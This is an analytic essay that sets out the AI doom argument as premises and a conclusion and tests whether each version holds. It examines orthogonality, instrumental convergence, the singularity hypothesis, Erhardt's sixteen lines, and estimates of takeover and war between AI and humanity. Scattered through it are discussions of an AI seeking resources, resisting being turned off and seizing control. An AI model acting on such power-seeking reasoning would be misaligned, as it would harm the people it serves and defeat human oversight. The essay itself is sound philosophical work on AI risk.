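# The AI doom argument as premises and conclusion

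## What was asked for, and what a formal argument must do

In the AI doom argument, some researchers and philosophers conclude that advanced artificial intelligence will probably either kill everyone or permanently take away humanity's control of its own future. That permanent loss of control is called disempowerment, whether or not humanity goes extinct. Stephen Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky published parts of the reasoning in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom presented it at book length in *Superintelligence* (2014). Its defenders have since restated it in essays, dialogues and long lists of unsolved problems, but only occasionally in numbered premises.

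In April 2023 the philosopher David Chalmers asked on Twitter whether "the argument for AGI ruin" had a canonical source, preferably one with "premises and a conclusion". (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can do the whole range of human intellectual work.) Chalmers (2016) had already distinguished the intelligence explosion, in which machines design ever more intelligent machines, from the speed explosion, in which they design ever faster ones, and had pointed out that either could happen without the other. He now wanted someone to separate the claims in the case for ruin in the same way.

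Yudkowsky replied, but the exchange did not go well. According to Erhardt's *Formulating the AI Doom Argument for Analytic Philosophers* (2023), Chalmers asked several times how the pieces of the argument fitted together, and Yudkowsky pointed him to lists of relevant considerations. Chalmers found "no clear central chain of reasoning" in what he read and eventually proposed a formulation himself. Erhardt thinks the two men partly talked past each other, since Yudkowsky was offering reasons when Chalmers was asking how they were arranged.

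A chain of premises shows how the conclusion depends on each premise, which a list of reasons can leave unclear. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had written a list of ten reasons, *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*. The first is that general intelligence is very powerful and that machines that can do science will probably surpass humans immediately or very quickly. A reader who doubts this cannot tell from the list whether the other nine reasons would still be enough to support the conclusion.

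Others shared Chalmers's impatience. Mowshowitz (2023), in *AI #8: People Can Do Reasonable Things*, reviewed people's explanations for never having improved on Bostrom's book and called them excuses, though he granted that the difficulties were real. He wanted a canonical explanation at every level of complexity that could adjust to what the reader already accepted. Virissimo paired Chalmers's question with a complaint from the economist Tyler Cowen, who said that after some twenty years of serious discussion "there isn't a single model done". Cowen, unlike Chalmers, was asking for a scientific model with its assumptions open to inspection. A set of premises is a more modest request, and one would probably need it before building such a model.

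### Five terms

Nearly every version of the argument draws on the same small vocabulary.

An agent's *utility function* assigns a number to each outcome, and the agent acts to make the expected number as high as it can. Suppose an agent assigns 10 to one outcome, 6 to a second and 0 to a third. It will choose the second outcome for certain over an even chance of the first or the third, because the gamble averages 5. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, by AI Impacts, treats maximizing expected utility as one notion of goal-directedness among others.

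*Alignment* means giving an AI the goals its developers intend; a misaligned AI has different goals. The term refers to what an AI pursues, not what it knows. An AI whose only goal was to make paperclips could still understand human wishes perfectly well, and would have a practical reason to study them if humans were around.

*Gradient descent* is the procedure used to train present-day AI. A neural network is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Gradient descent measures the network's error on some examples, calculates whether a small increase or decrease in each parameter would reduce that error, adjusts all the parameters slightly in those directions, and repeats. Developers choose the examples and the measure of error, and the repeated adjustments determine the parameters' values.

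The *orthogonality thesis* is the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) explain in *Artificial Intelligence* that Bostrom's case for it depends on treating intelligence as skill at finding effective means to an end. The thesis is about which combinations are possible, not which of them anybody is likely to build.

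*Instrumental convergence* is the claim that some means, such as survival and resources, are useful for a wide range of final goals. Bales and colleagues give the example of an AI whose only goal is to prove mathematical theorems. It could use money to hire research assistants or to pay for computers that search for proofs. They limit the claim to a wide range of goals because an agent whose goal was to do nothing would have little use for money.

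### Valid, sound, and uncertain

Philosophers call an argument valid when its conclusion must be true if all its premises are true. The argument "all metals conduct electricity; rubber is a metal; therefore rubber conducts electricity" is valid, but it does not support its conclusion because rubber is not a metal. If we replace rubber with copper, the argument becomes sound, meaning it is valid and its premises are true.

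A weaker first premise makes the argument invalid: most metals sink in water; lithium is a metal; therefore lithium sinks in water. Both premises are true, but lithium floats. The inference is reasonable for someone who knows nothing else about lithium, but it is invalid because "most" allows exceptions. Writers on the doom argument often make the same kind of inference when they move from a claim about most possible goals to a claim about the goal that some actual machine will have. Erhardt, who set out his own version in sixteen numbered lines, acknowledges that not all of his steps are deductively valid.

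Anyone can make an invalid argument valid by adding a premise. The argument "Most metals sink, and lithium is a metal, so lithium sinks" is invalid, but it becomes valid if we add the premise "If most metals sink and lithium is a metal, then lithium sinks." Anyone who doubted the inference can now doubt the added premise instead. This is useful when an argument is disputed, because a critic can quote the premise and deny it, but it doesn't give the conclusion any more support.

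Nobody is certain of the premises in this debate. A valid argument still has something to offer someone who is only fairly confident of them. Validity guarantees that the conclusion is true in every case in which all the premises are true, and it may be true in other cases besides. So the conclusion must be at least as probable as the premises are jointly:

P(conclusion) ≥ P(all premises true)

Suppose a reader gives each of two premises a probability of 0.8. Each has a 0.2 chance of being false, so the chance that at least one is false is at most 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. The probability that both are true is therefore at least 0.6, however they depend on each other. It is exactly 0.6 if the premises are never false together, 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 if they are independent, and 0.8 if they are true in exactly the same circumstances.

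The conclusion's guaranteed minimum probability falls quickly as premises are added. Five premises at 0.8 each guarantee no minimum above zero, because the five chances of error could together cover every case. If the premises are independent, the minimum is about 0.33. A final step that is only plausible lowers the minimum further. If two independent premises at 0.8 each would make the conclusion 90% likely without entailing it, the minimum falls from 0.64 to about 0.58.

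These figures are lower bounds on the chance of ruin. If a particular chain guarantees only 0.33, the actual chance may be higher, because ruin might come about in ways that the chain does not describe. Mowshowitz complains about people who ask for a concrete scenario, find one step in it that they disbelieve, and conclude that they can stop worrying. He is right about the logic. But his own view, that the bad outcome is highly robust and will arrive by one route if not by another, is also a substantial claim that needs its own premises, and a critic is entitled to ask for them.

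### How strong a conclusion?

"AI will ruin humanity" can mean at least three different conclusions: that ruin is possible, likely by default, or nearly certain. Each needs different premises, and much confusion comes from defending one conclusion with the premises for another.

Premises about possibility are enough to show that ruin is possible. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon summarised their reconstruction of such an argument in *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid*. The argument's premises are the orthogonality thesis and the claim that a superintelligent machine is possible and would be out of human control. Its conclusion is that such a machine might have a goal at odds with human existence. Because the conclusion is only that the machine might have such a goal, a person could accept the whole argument and still put the chance of disaster at one in a million.

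The claim that ruin is likely by default is about how people actually make AI. Its defender has to show that the methods in use would, more often than not, produce a system with dangerous goals, and that such a system would be able to act on them. Orthogonality does not establish this, since a capable system with dangerous goals could be possible but very rare. "By default" also adds the condition that nobody does anything unusual enough to prevent the outcome. To argue that ruin is likely without that condition, one needs a further premise about what developers and governments will do.

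Near certainty requires much more. Every link must be close to certain, and the argument must also rule out the escapes. By the floor rule, five premises guarantee a probability of 0.95 only if the doubts about them total no more than 0.05, an average of one per cent each. One could instead argue that many separate routes lead to ruin, so that no single chain has to be so certain, but each route then needs its own argument.

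People who work on the subject hold views across this whole range. Bales and colleagues describe a small but vocal group of pessimists, including Yudkowsky, who take extinction to be the default outcome of advanced AI. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at more than 10%, and others, such as David Thorstad, doubt that the risk is that serious. Bales and colleagues advise reading the usual arguments "as aiming at plausibility rather than very high probability or proof". That seems a fair description of most of them, though the most pessimistic authors claim more for their own. The weaker conclusion still matters, because it would be extraordinary to accept a 10% chance of catastrophe from any other industry.

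Uncertainty can also enter a premise in two ways that are easy to confuse. A reader may be unsure whether the premise is true, and the premise may itself be about a probability. A reader who is 80% confident that "a misaligned AI would be at least 90% likely to seek power" should put the probability that such an AI would seek power at 72% or higher. Even when a premise contains the words "very likely", readers still have to ask how likely the premise is to be true.

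The conclusion varies in content as well as strength. Bensinger (2023), in *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, concludes that early AGI will very likely kill all humans. He says he chose to focus on human survival partly because ordinary readers would see at once why it matters. He cares more about the claim that such systems would not replace humanity with anything else of significant value. An argument that AI would only disempower humanity has to establish less than either of these claims requires, because a machine could take control and leave people alive.

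### A chain, or an accumulation of evidence

Bensinger wrote that piece in answer to Chalmers and began by questioning the request. He said people actually expect ruin because of a probabilistic update on many lines of evidence, not a crisp deductive argument. He added that the observations that weighed most differ from person to person. He still offered five premises and a conclusion, but called the form "pseudo-deductive" and said it was meant to organise discussion.

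The contrast he has in mind is real, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose someone starts with odds of 1:4 on ruin (20%) and then finds three pieces of evidence. Each is twice as likely to turn up in a world heading for ruin as in one that is not, and the pieces are independent of one another within either kind of world. Each piece doubles the odds, so together they raise them to 8:4, or about 67%. If one piece turns out to be mistaken, the odds fall to even. The person is less confident but still has a case for ruin, whereas a deductive argument would fail if it lost a premise.

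Bensinger may well be right about how he and his colleagues came to their view. But an accumulation of evidence needs to be set out as much as a deduction does, because an outsider cannot check it without knowing what the pieces of evidence are, how strongly each is supposed to count, and how far they overlap. When Chalmers asked for canonical cases for individual premises, Bensinger replied that he did not think there was a single canonical source, and that many of the arguments supported several premises at once. If two considerations rest on the same underlying thought, doubling the odds for each counts that thought twice.

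A premise list helps people find out where they disagree. Bensinger notes that readers can name the premise they want to examine. Erhardt does not think his sixteen lines are always better than an essay, but he says they are short and force the author to see how the ideas fit together. Critics have the most use for such a list. In December 2023, eight months after Chalmers asked his question, Matthew Barnett wanted to write a reply to the case for existential risk from AI. He disagreed with points throughout the case and could not tell which of his disagreements his opponents would think important. In *What is the current most representative EA AI x-risk argument?*, Barnett (2023) was still asking which text to answer.

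## The two-premise version: superintelligence and orthogonality

The shortest serious version of the argument has two premises. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstructed it from the writings of Bostrom and others:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Therefore superintelligent AI poses an existential risk to humanity.

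The first premise is called the singularity claim, and the second is called the orthogonality thesis. "Existential risk" here means a risk of human extinction.

Taken strictly, the argument is incomplete, because neither premise mentions existential risk and so nothing connects them to the conclusion. When readers discussed the paper in an online forum, Müller offered a tighter form:

1. If there is a realistic prospect of a superintelligent AI that is out of human control and can have any goals, then AI poses an existential risk to humanity.
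2. There is a realistic prospect of such an AI.
3. Therefore AI poses an existential risk to humanity.

This argument is modus ponens: if P then Q; P; therefore Q. It is valid, because if P were true and Q false, the first premise would be false. Any fault must therefore lie in a premise, and Müller doubts the second. He questions whether one machine could be intelligent enough to escape human control and still be able to have any goal at all.

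### Two meanings of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon accept both original premises but think "intelligence" changes meaning between them. The singularity claim is about *general intelligence*, the kind humans have, but more of it. A machine that had it would outdo people at virtually everything, presumably including thinking about what is worth doing. The orthogonality thesis is about *instrumental intelligence*, or skill at finding means to a goal the agent already has. The thesis is easy to believe on that definition, since a chess program can get much stronger while its aim stays the same.

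An argument commits the fallacy of equivocation when its key word changes meaning. For example, someone might argue that rivers have banks and banks lend money, so rivers have something that lends money. Each premise is true in its own sense of "bank", but the conclusion doesn't follow. The doom argument has the same flaw if "intelligence" means general intelligence in the superintelligence premise and instrumental intelligence in the orthogonality premise. Saying that general intelligence includes the instrumental kind doesn't fix this, because orthogonality would then cover only part of the machine's intelligence, and the rest might include the ability to question its goals.

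The remedy is to use one meaning of "intelligence" in both premises. If that meaning is general intelligence, Müller and Cannon think the second premise becomes hard to believe, because people reflect on their goals. Someone raised to count grains of sand could ask whether this was a good way to live, decide that it wasn't, and stop. They say defenders of orthogonality would have to claim that intelligent agents can't reflect on their goals, can but wouldn't, would never revise them, or would revise them but not act accordingly. They reject all four claims because humans sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the new ones.

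That evidence is too weak to refute orthogonality, which is a claim about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. Some intelligent agents give up bad goals, but this doesn't show that every sufficiently intelligent agent must, and many people have thought hard about terrible goals and kept them. Müller and Cannon also take the thesis to mean that intelligence is unrelated to the ability to reflect on goals. The thesis doesn't imply this, since an agent can examine a goal and keep it.

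If "intelligence" means instrumental intelligence in both premises, orthogonality is easy to defend but the singularity claim is hard to defend. AlphaGo, a program that plays Go better than any human, has plenty of instrumental intelligence but threatens nobody, because it considers nothing beyond the board. Omohundro imagined a chess computer that does consider the world beyond the board, and works out that it would play better with more computing power, a secure electricity supply, and perhaps no humans around to interfere.

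Müller and Cannon reply that this machine has widened its frame, meaning the range of things it treats as relevant to its problem. They regard this ability as a mark of general intelligence and illustrate it by comparing a foot soldier with the general of an army. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out an order, while the general has to keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war.

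Müller and Cannon then imagine a vastly improved AlphaGo. According to the argument's defenders, it can think that it could rob a bank to bribe its opponent, or that it can't win if somebody turns it off. Yet on their view it seems unable to think that keeping promises is better than breaking them, or that some things matter more than Go. Müller and Cannon call this distinction arbitrary and ask why a machine that can think of killing everyone can't ask whether its goal is any good.

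They consider two repairs. The first is to hold that no goal is better than any other, so the machine would have nothing to discover by reflecting on its goals, but a defender would have to state and justify that assumption. The second is to suppose that the machine might see that its goal was wrong and have no motivation to change it, but then the argument would no longer need orthogonality. They conclude that nobody has yet given a sound argument of this kind, though they say they may be mistaken. They also accept that a merely instrumental AI could do great damage if people designed or used it badly.

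### Häggström's reply

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), the mathematician Olle Häggström answered that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He agrees that a superintelligent machine could reflect on its goals, since people can and it would outdo them. He also thinks it would act on whatever goals it ended up with, because he defines an AI's goal as whatever the AI acts to achieve. But he expects, based only on means-end reasoning, that it would rarely revise its final goal.

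Suppose a machine whose goal is to maximise the number of paperclips could switch to preserving ecosystems instead. Its present goal is the only standard it has for comparing the two, so it would choose whichever goal would lead to more paperclips. That would usually be its present one.

A paperclip maximiser would change its goal in exceptional cases. For example, a more powerful machine might threaten to destroy every paperclip it found unless the maximiser changed its goal, and promise to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it did. The maximiser would then change its goal in order to get more paperclips. This is still instrumental reasoning, and Häggström says he can't think of any aspect of intelligence that wouldn't serve some goal.

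His answer to the charge of arbitrariness depends on an ambiguity in the word "accessible". A thought is accessible to a machine in the weak sense if the machine can consider whether it is true, and in the strong sense if the machine can also conclude that it is. A superintelligent Go player could consider whether killing all humans has negative utility. But if "negative utility" means "fewer games of Go won", the claim is false when killing them doesn't change the number of wins, and a more intelligent machine is less likely to believe it. Being unable to believe a falsehood, such as that the moon is made of green cheese, doesn't make a machine less intelligent.

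This answer assumes that words like "better" refer to the machine's own goal. Häggström is sceptical of moral realism, the view that there are moral truths independent of anyone's goals, but he takes it seriously. He points out that for realism to restrain the machine, any sufficiently intelligent agent would also have to be able to discover the moral truths, and knowing them would have to compel it to act on them. He calls the combination of realism and these two conditions the "Moral Realism Tall Order".

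If all three are true, most of his defence fails, as he acknowledges. He also admits some circularity, because he assumed that a machine could have a stable goal of making paperclips, which is part of what a realist of this kind would deny. Chalmers had earlier raised the same issue as a dispute between Hume, who held that a perfectly rational agent can have any values, and Kant, who held that some values are more rational than others. Chalmers leaned towards Hume but wasn't certain.

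Even a machine that discovered and obeyed the true morality might not spare us. Häggström cites Bostrom's example in which the true morality requires maximizing pleasure. The machine would then have reason to convert all available matter, including human brains, into whatever arrangement produces the most pleasure per kilogram.

This reply answers the charge of equivocation, because "intelligence" can mean skill at achieving goals in a wide range of environments in both premises. A machine that is good enough at this could consider electricity supplies, human psychology and moral philosophy, all in the service of a goal that it has no reason to abandon. But the argument still needs another premise, that understanding morality would not by itself make such a machine behave morally. That premise seems more likely true than false, but the argument should include it explicitly. Häggström's reasoning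 also assumes an agent that judges every proposed change by its current goal. An agent with a fixed utility function does this by definition, but real machines may not be agents of that kind.

### From a possible bad goal to a likely one

Orthogonality implies that a disastrous goal is possible, but not that it is likely. This is a second gap in the argument, separate from the question of what "intelligence" means. A pack of cards can be in any order, but the order of a new pack depends on how the factory packs it. In the same way, a machine's goals depend on how people make it.

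The conditional version also has this gap, but it is harder to see because "can have any goals" is ambiguous. If the phrase means only that every combination of intelligence and goal is possible in principle, the first premise is doubtful, since a goal that is possible in principle might have no real chance of occurring. If it means that, for all we know, the machine might really have any goal, including a lethal one, the first premise is reasonable, but orthogonality no longer supports the second. Supporting the second premise would then require evidence about how developers choose and instil goals.

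Häggström reads the conclusion as a claim about probability, where a risk is a nonzero chance that something will go wrong. He reasons that uncertainty about moral realism lowers that chance but doesn't reduce it to zero, so the conclusion stands. This establishes very little, because the two premises are compatible with both a large chance and a tiny one. Suppose the chance of an uncontrolled superintelligence is 50%, and that it would carry out any lethal goal it had. If the chance of it having such a goal is 90%, the chance of extinction by this route is 45%. If the chance of it having such a goal is one in a million, the chance of extinction is one in two million.

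Häggström doesn't want to base any argument on tiny probabilities, and he puts the existential risk from AI over the next hundred years at about 10%. He reasonably refers readers to a book for his reasons, since the two-premise argument couldn't justify the estimate.

If the orthogonality thesis is true, intelligence alone doesn't guarantee that a machine clever enough to be dangerous will also be good. To conclude that catastrophe is likely, one also has to show either that dangerous goals are so common among possible goals that a machine would probably have one, or that the way people train AI tends to produce them.

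### Will there be superintelligence?

The first premise also needs support. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, argued for its first half in three steps. He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one that exceeds the most intelligent human by at least as much as that human exceeds a mouse.

1. Before long there will be AI, unless something prevents it.
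2. If there is AI, then AI+ will follow soon after, unless something prevents it.
3. If there is AI+, then AI++ will follow soon after, unless something prevents it.
4. Therefore there will be AI++ before too long, unless something prevents it.

The argument is valid because two uses of modus ponens lead from AI to AI+ and from AI+ to AI++. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. The escape clause covers anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to proceed. It doesn't cover a lack of that ability. If it did, the conclusion would be nearly trivial.

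Chalmers supported the first step by arguing that the brain is a machine, that we will eventually be able to simulate it closely, and that a close enough simulation would count as AI. He added that if blind evolution could produce human intelligence, deliberate engineers should manage it faster. He supported the second step by arguing that people will probably make AI by a method they can improve, such as machine learning. A better learning algorithm may well produce a more intelligent machine, whereas people can't have more intelligent children by getting better at conceiving them.

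The third step depends on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation of machines designs a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, the forty-ninth generation will be more than a hundred times as intelligent as the machine that started the process. But if the gains halve each time, to 5%, 2.5% and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21%. Chalmers mentioned this possibility himself and thought diminishing returns were perhaps the most serious obstacle of their kind. In favour of proportionality, he observed that the difference between Alan Turing and an average person was fairly small, yet it enabled Turing to design a computer when the average person designs nothing of importance.

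Thorstad (2024) argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that this observation is much too weak as evidence. It covers only one moment, near the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were still plentiful. It also conflates intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and still unable to design a computer.

Thorstad also gives reasons to expect growth to slow. He reports that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research fell from over forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. Research productivity in the chip industry fell eighteenfold from 1971 to 2014, and the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling only because the industry spent vastly more on research. Bottlenecks can also limit growth. If engineers can speed up nine tenths of a computation without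 limit but not the remaining tenth, the whole computation can become at most ten times faster. Machines also need energy and materials, and chip makers are already working close to the size of atoms.

His last reason is that exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear gains in performance, for example in chess, Go and weather prediction. But whether gains are linear depends on the scale used. A chess player's rating rises by equal steps when the odds of beating a given opponent are multiplied by equal factors, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds. Chalmers had already conceded that his argument could succeed on one measure of intelligence and fail on another. Until someone says which measure matters for designing AI, linear gains are weak evidence for either side.

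Progress can speed up even if research has diminishing returns. Suppose each doubling of intelligence takes one and a half times as much research as the one before, but also doubles the amount of research that AI systems do in a year. Each doubling then takes three quarters as long as the last, so progress speeds up. If each doubling instead took twice as much research as the one before, and multiplied the amount done in a year by one and a half, progress would slow down. Thorstad is right that the defenders have to argue for their growth rates, and that such growth couldn't go on for ever.

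He also attacks a stronger claim than the two-premise argument needs, which is that intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate for a long period, as in a model of Bostrom's where it grows a thousandfold in under eighteen months. The first premise would be true even if superintelligence arrived slowly. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* takes a position in between, that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable but AI systems might still improve themselves enough in a short time to matter for safety.

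Slower growth does weaken the other half of the premise, that superintelligent AI would be out of human control. Thorstad notes that it would give people more time to learn and react, and rivals more time to compete for power. Chalmers argued that a superintelligence confined to a simulated world would get out if it could communicate with us and wanted to leave, because it would know how to persuade us. That is plausible, but "wanted to leave" is an assumption about its goals, and Chalmers's three steps are only about its intelligence.

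A more recent objection is that a machine may have no reliable way to tell whether it is improving. A program can learn Go by playing against itself because the rules determine who has won. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) makes the general point that a system can learn from its own output when something independent of it determines what counts as success. Broad self-improvement is harder because the standard of success may itself need improving, and the system might drift towards whatever satisfies its own faulty test. The objection is weaker where outside checks are available, as in much of programming and mathematics.

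Test results strengthen the early steps of Chalmers's argument more than the last one. Thorstad suggested François Chollet's ARC puzzles, which test how efficiently a system picks up new skills, as one possible measure of intelligence. Most people find the original puzzles fairly easy. AI systems made little progress on them for several years after Chollet published them in 2019, and then their scores rose steeply. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that nobody was close to finding the right algorithms, and a rise like this makes human-level AI more plausible. But a score that stops at 100% can't show sustained exponential growth, and it doesn't separate gains made by AI systems designing other AI from gains due to human engineers and larger budgets. To test the proportionality thesis, someone would have to hold the people and the computing power fixed and measure how much more a better AI improves its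 successor.

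## The sixteen-line version, checked line by line

If the orthogonality thesis is true, a powerful AI could have terrible goals. In his May 2023 formulation, Jonathan Erhardt tries to show that it probably would. He argues that hostile goals are very common among possible goals and that the usual training method is bad at avoiding them. Erhardt works on artificial intelligence and the philosophy of mind, according to the University of Zurich's page *Jonathan Erhardt*.

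The sixteen lines make up four short arguments. In lines 1–3, Erhardt explains why alignment matters. In lines 4–9, which he calls the doom argument, he concludes that AI will most likely end up with a hostile utility function. In lines 10–13, he defends the premise in line 4, that most possible utility functions are hostile to human values. In lines 14–16, he defends the premise in line 8, that gradient descent is an unreliable way to give an AI its goals.

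| Line | Claim, in paraphrase | Kind | Is the inference valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Giving a powerful AI a utility function moves the world a long way towards what that function ranks highest. | Empirical claim | Premise |
| 2 | If we fail at alignment, we give a powerful AI a utility function hostile to human values. | Offered as a possible definition; really an empirical claim | Premise |
| 3 | So if we fail at alignment, the world moves a long way towards being hostile to human values. | Inference from 1 and 2 | Only if "hostile" has its strong sense |
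| 4 | Most possible utility functions are hostile to human values. | Restates 13 | See 13 |
| 5 | If most are hostile, an unreliable process will most likely pick a hostile one. | Empirical claim | Premise |
| 6 | So an unreliable process will most likely give an AI a hostile utility function. | Inference from 4 and 5 | Yes |
| 7 | We will use gradient descent to give AIs their utility functions. | Empirical claim | Premise |
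| 8 | Gradient descent is an unreliable process for doing this. | Restates 16 | See 16 |
| 9 | So we will most likely give AI a hostile utility function. | Inference from 6, 7 and 8 | Only if 6 covers every unreliable process |
| 10 | How far an agent can satisfy a utility function typically depends on the resources it uses. | Empirical claim | Premise |
| 11 | Resources are limited. | Empirical claim | Premise |
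| 12 | So any two different utility functions typically compete. | Inference from 10 and 11 | No |
| 13 | So most possible utility functions are hostile to human values. | Inference from 12 | No in the strong sense; nearly in the weak sense |
| 14 | Natural selection was unreliable: it gave humans proxy goals instead of the goal of spreading their genes. | Empirical claim | Premise |
| 15 | Gradient descent is similar to natural selection. | Empirical claim | Premise |
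| 16 | So gradient descent is unreliable too. | Inference from 14 and 15 | No; an argument from analogy |

Erhardt acknowledged that not every step is deductively valid. He also asked whether line 2 is true by definition and whether lines 14–16 are an argument from analogy. He said he could think of more arguments for lines 4 and 8 and invited readers to suggest better wording. The verdicts in the table go further than his remarks, and neither they nor the repairs suggested below are his.

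Of the six inferences, only line 6 is valid as it stands. Like Müller's tighter argument, it uses modus ponens. Some of the others need only a small rewording to become valid, but rewording one line sometimes removes the support for another.

### Two senses of "hostile"

Erhardt gives only one reason for thinking that most utility functions are hostile to human values, which is that resources are limited. Energy that an AI uses to make paperclips cannot heat houses. In lines 10–13, then, "hostile" has its weak sense, meaning that pursuing the utility function competes with human values for limited resources.

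In lines 2 and 3, "hostile" needs a much stronger sense, because those lines are about what happens to the world if alignment fails. There, a utility function is hostile if a powerful agent pursuing it would leave the world catastrophically bad by human values. Erhardt needs the weak sense to show that hostile functions are common and the strong sense to show that they are disastrous. Müller and Cannon found the same kind of fault in the two-premise argument, where a different word shifts in meaning.

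The weak sense of "hostile" covers a great deal. AI Impacts imagines one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. Everything could be a red cube, but if there isn't enough energy for both projects, the two people are competitors. By that standard any two humans have hostile values, at least if each could use more money, land or time than is available. Even a well-aligned AI could count as hostile. For example, if a company wanted an AI to maximise its profits and got exactly that, the AI would compete for resources with almost everybody else.

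In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith asks whether humans could also be hostile to each other in the strong sense. Some writers on AI risk hold that if a sufficiently powerful agent optimises for values slightly different from ours, the result will probably be worthless to us. Carlsmith asks why that reasoning would not make most humans "paperclippers" relative to each other. For example, classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, have a lot in common in everyday life with negative utilitarians, who want as little suffering as possible. But with unlimited power, the first group would fill the universe with bliss and the second would empty it.

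Carlsmith doesn't endorse that conclusion, and he thinks a great many humans would do far better with such power than a paperclip maximiser would. A commenter in a forum thread about his essay, *I still endorse my Reducing Goodhart sequence*, made a related objection. The commenter argued that if adding powerful beings with different values were always bad for us, ordinary population growth would be too, so an argument that implies both is probably wrong. Another replied that people's concerns overlap, since almost nobody wants to remove the oxygen from the atmosphere and most people care somewhat about what happens to others.

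The reply seems right about ordinary people, and it identifies something lines 10–13 leave out. How dangerous a competitor is depends partly on how much its values overlap with ours and partly on how much power it has.

The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), points out that most conflicts don't end in war, because war destroys things that both sides want. He uses a standard bargaining model, which an example with invented numbers can illustrate. An AI and humanity dispute resources worth 100. In a war, the AI would have a 60% chance of winning all of them, and each side would lose 10 in the fighting, whoever won. On average the AI would end up with 60 − 10 = 50 and humanity with 40 − 10 = 30. If they divided the resources 60 to 40 instead, each side would be 10 better off.

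Goldstein nevertheless thinks war between AI and humanity is fairly likely. Each side might misjudge the other's strength, and humanity couldn't trust a bargain with an AI that was growing more powerful and might later demand better terms. He limits his model to AIs with roughly human-level power. It doesn't apply to a vastly stronger AI, which would lose almost nothing by fighting us, just as a person loses almost nothing by stepping on an anthill.

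An AI with that much power might still not kill everyone. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates that keeping humans alive would probably take well under a billionth of the resources that the AIs could eventually reach, so an AI that cared about us only slightly might do it. The notes call the subject very speculative, but guess that if misaligned AIs took over, about half of the people then alive would die on average and the chance of extinction would be around 25%. They put the chance that the AIs would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive at about 85%, while one reader who followed the same reasoning put it at no more than 10–15%. Humans would lose control of their future even if the AIs kept them alive, so a utility function could be hostile in the strong sense without being lethal.

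The smallest repair is to add a premise that connects the two senses:

*If an agent is powerful enough to take the resources that human values need, then most utility functions that compete with human values for resources would lead it to make the world catastrophically bad by human values.*

The word "most" allows for exceptions such as an AI with nearly human values. Anyone who adds this premise has to defend it both by pointing to limited resources and by offering a reason to think that few of the competing functions give any weight to what humans want.

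Lines 10–12 have smaller faults. If "typically" means "more often than not", line 10 is true if 60% of utility functions depend heavily on resources. But the chance that two functions picked independently at random both depend heavily on resources would then be 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so trade-offs between two utility functions might not be typical. Line 12 also fails for some functions that differ only in their numbers. If one AI counts each paperclip as 1 and another counts each paperclip as 2, they have different utility functions but would make the same choices.

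Both problems disappear if Erhardt compares each utility function directly with human values. The argument would then be that more resources would help satisfy both most utility functions and human values, that both draw on the same limited supply, and that most utility functions therefore compete with human values. This is close to valid in the weak sense. As AI Impacts notes, there would still be exceptions for goals that an agent can fully satisfy with modest resources and for goals that concern only the near future.

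### Failing at alignment

Erhardt wonders whether line 2 is an analytic truth, one that holds because of what its words mean, like "all bachelors are unmarried". It isn't if alignment means giving an AI the goals its developers intend, because developers then fail at alignment whenever the AI has some other goal, even a harmless one.

For example, a company might want an AI to run its factories for decades but get one whose only goal is to win its current chess game. The company would have failed at alignment, but the AI would have no reason to gather resources for the distant future.

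A near miss might also be harmless. AI Impacts points out that humans differ from one another even after thinking carefully about their values, so "human values" covers a range, and a slightly misaligned AI's values could fall within it. Training might also produce an AI with no stable utility function. AI Impacts imagines a robot that tidies a house by following a huge number of reflexes, such as raising its hands at a certain position in the kitchen, without having any plan to tidy the universe.

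Line 2 is true by definition if "failing at alignment" means "giving a powerful AI a hostile utility function". But then ordinary evidence of misalignment, such as a chatbot that ignores its instructions, wouldn't show that we are likely to fail.

Line 2 also has its conditional backwards. In line 9 Erhardt concludes that AI will most likely have a hostile utility function, and in line 3 he describes what happens if we fail at alignment. To connect these, he needs the premise that if an AI has a hostile utility function, then we have failed at alignment. Line 2 is the converse: if we fail at alignment, then the AI has a hostile utility function. He can't use that to infer from an AI's hostility that we failed at alignment.

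The reversed premise is easier to accept than line 2, since few developers would give an AI a hostile goal on purpose. But Erhardt doesn't need either premise. The smallest repair is to delete lines 2 and 3 and apply line 1 directly to an AI with a hostile utility function. If such an AI is powerful, it will move the world a long way towards what its utility function ranks highest, whether or not anyone calls this a failure of alignment.

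### Unreliable and random

In line 5 Erhardt claims that if most possible utility functions are hostile, then an unreliable process will most likely pick a hostile one. A process is unreliable if it often fails to give the result its users want, but we learn little from this about what it gives them instead. Most of the Earth's surface is sea, but a bad archer in Kansas can miss her target often without any of her arrows landing in the sea.

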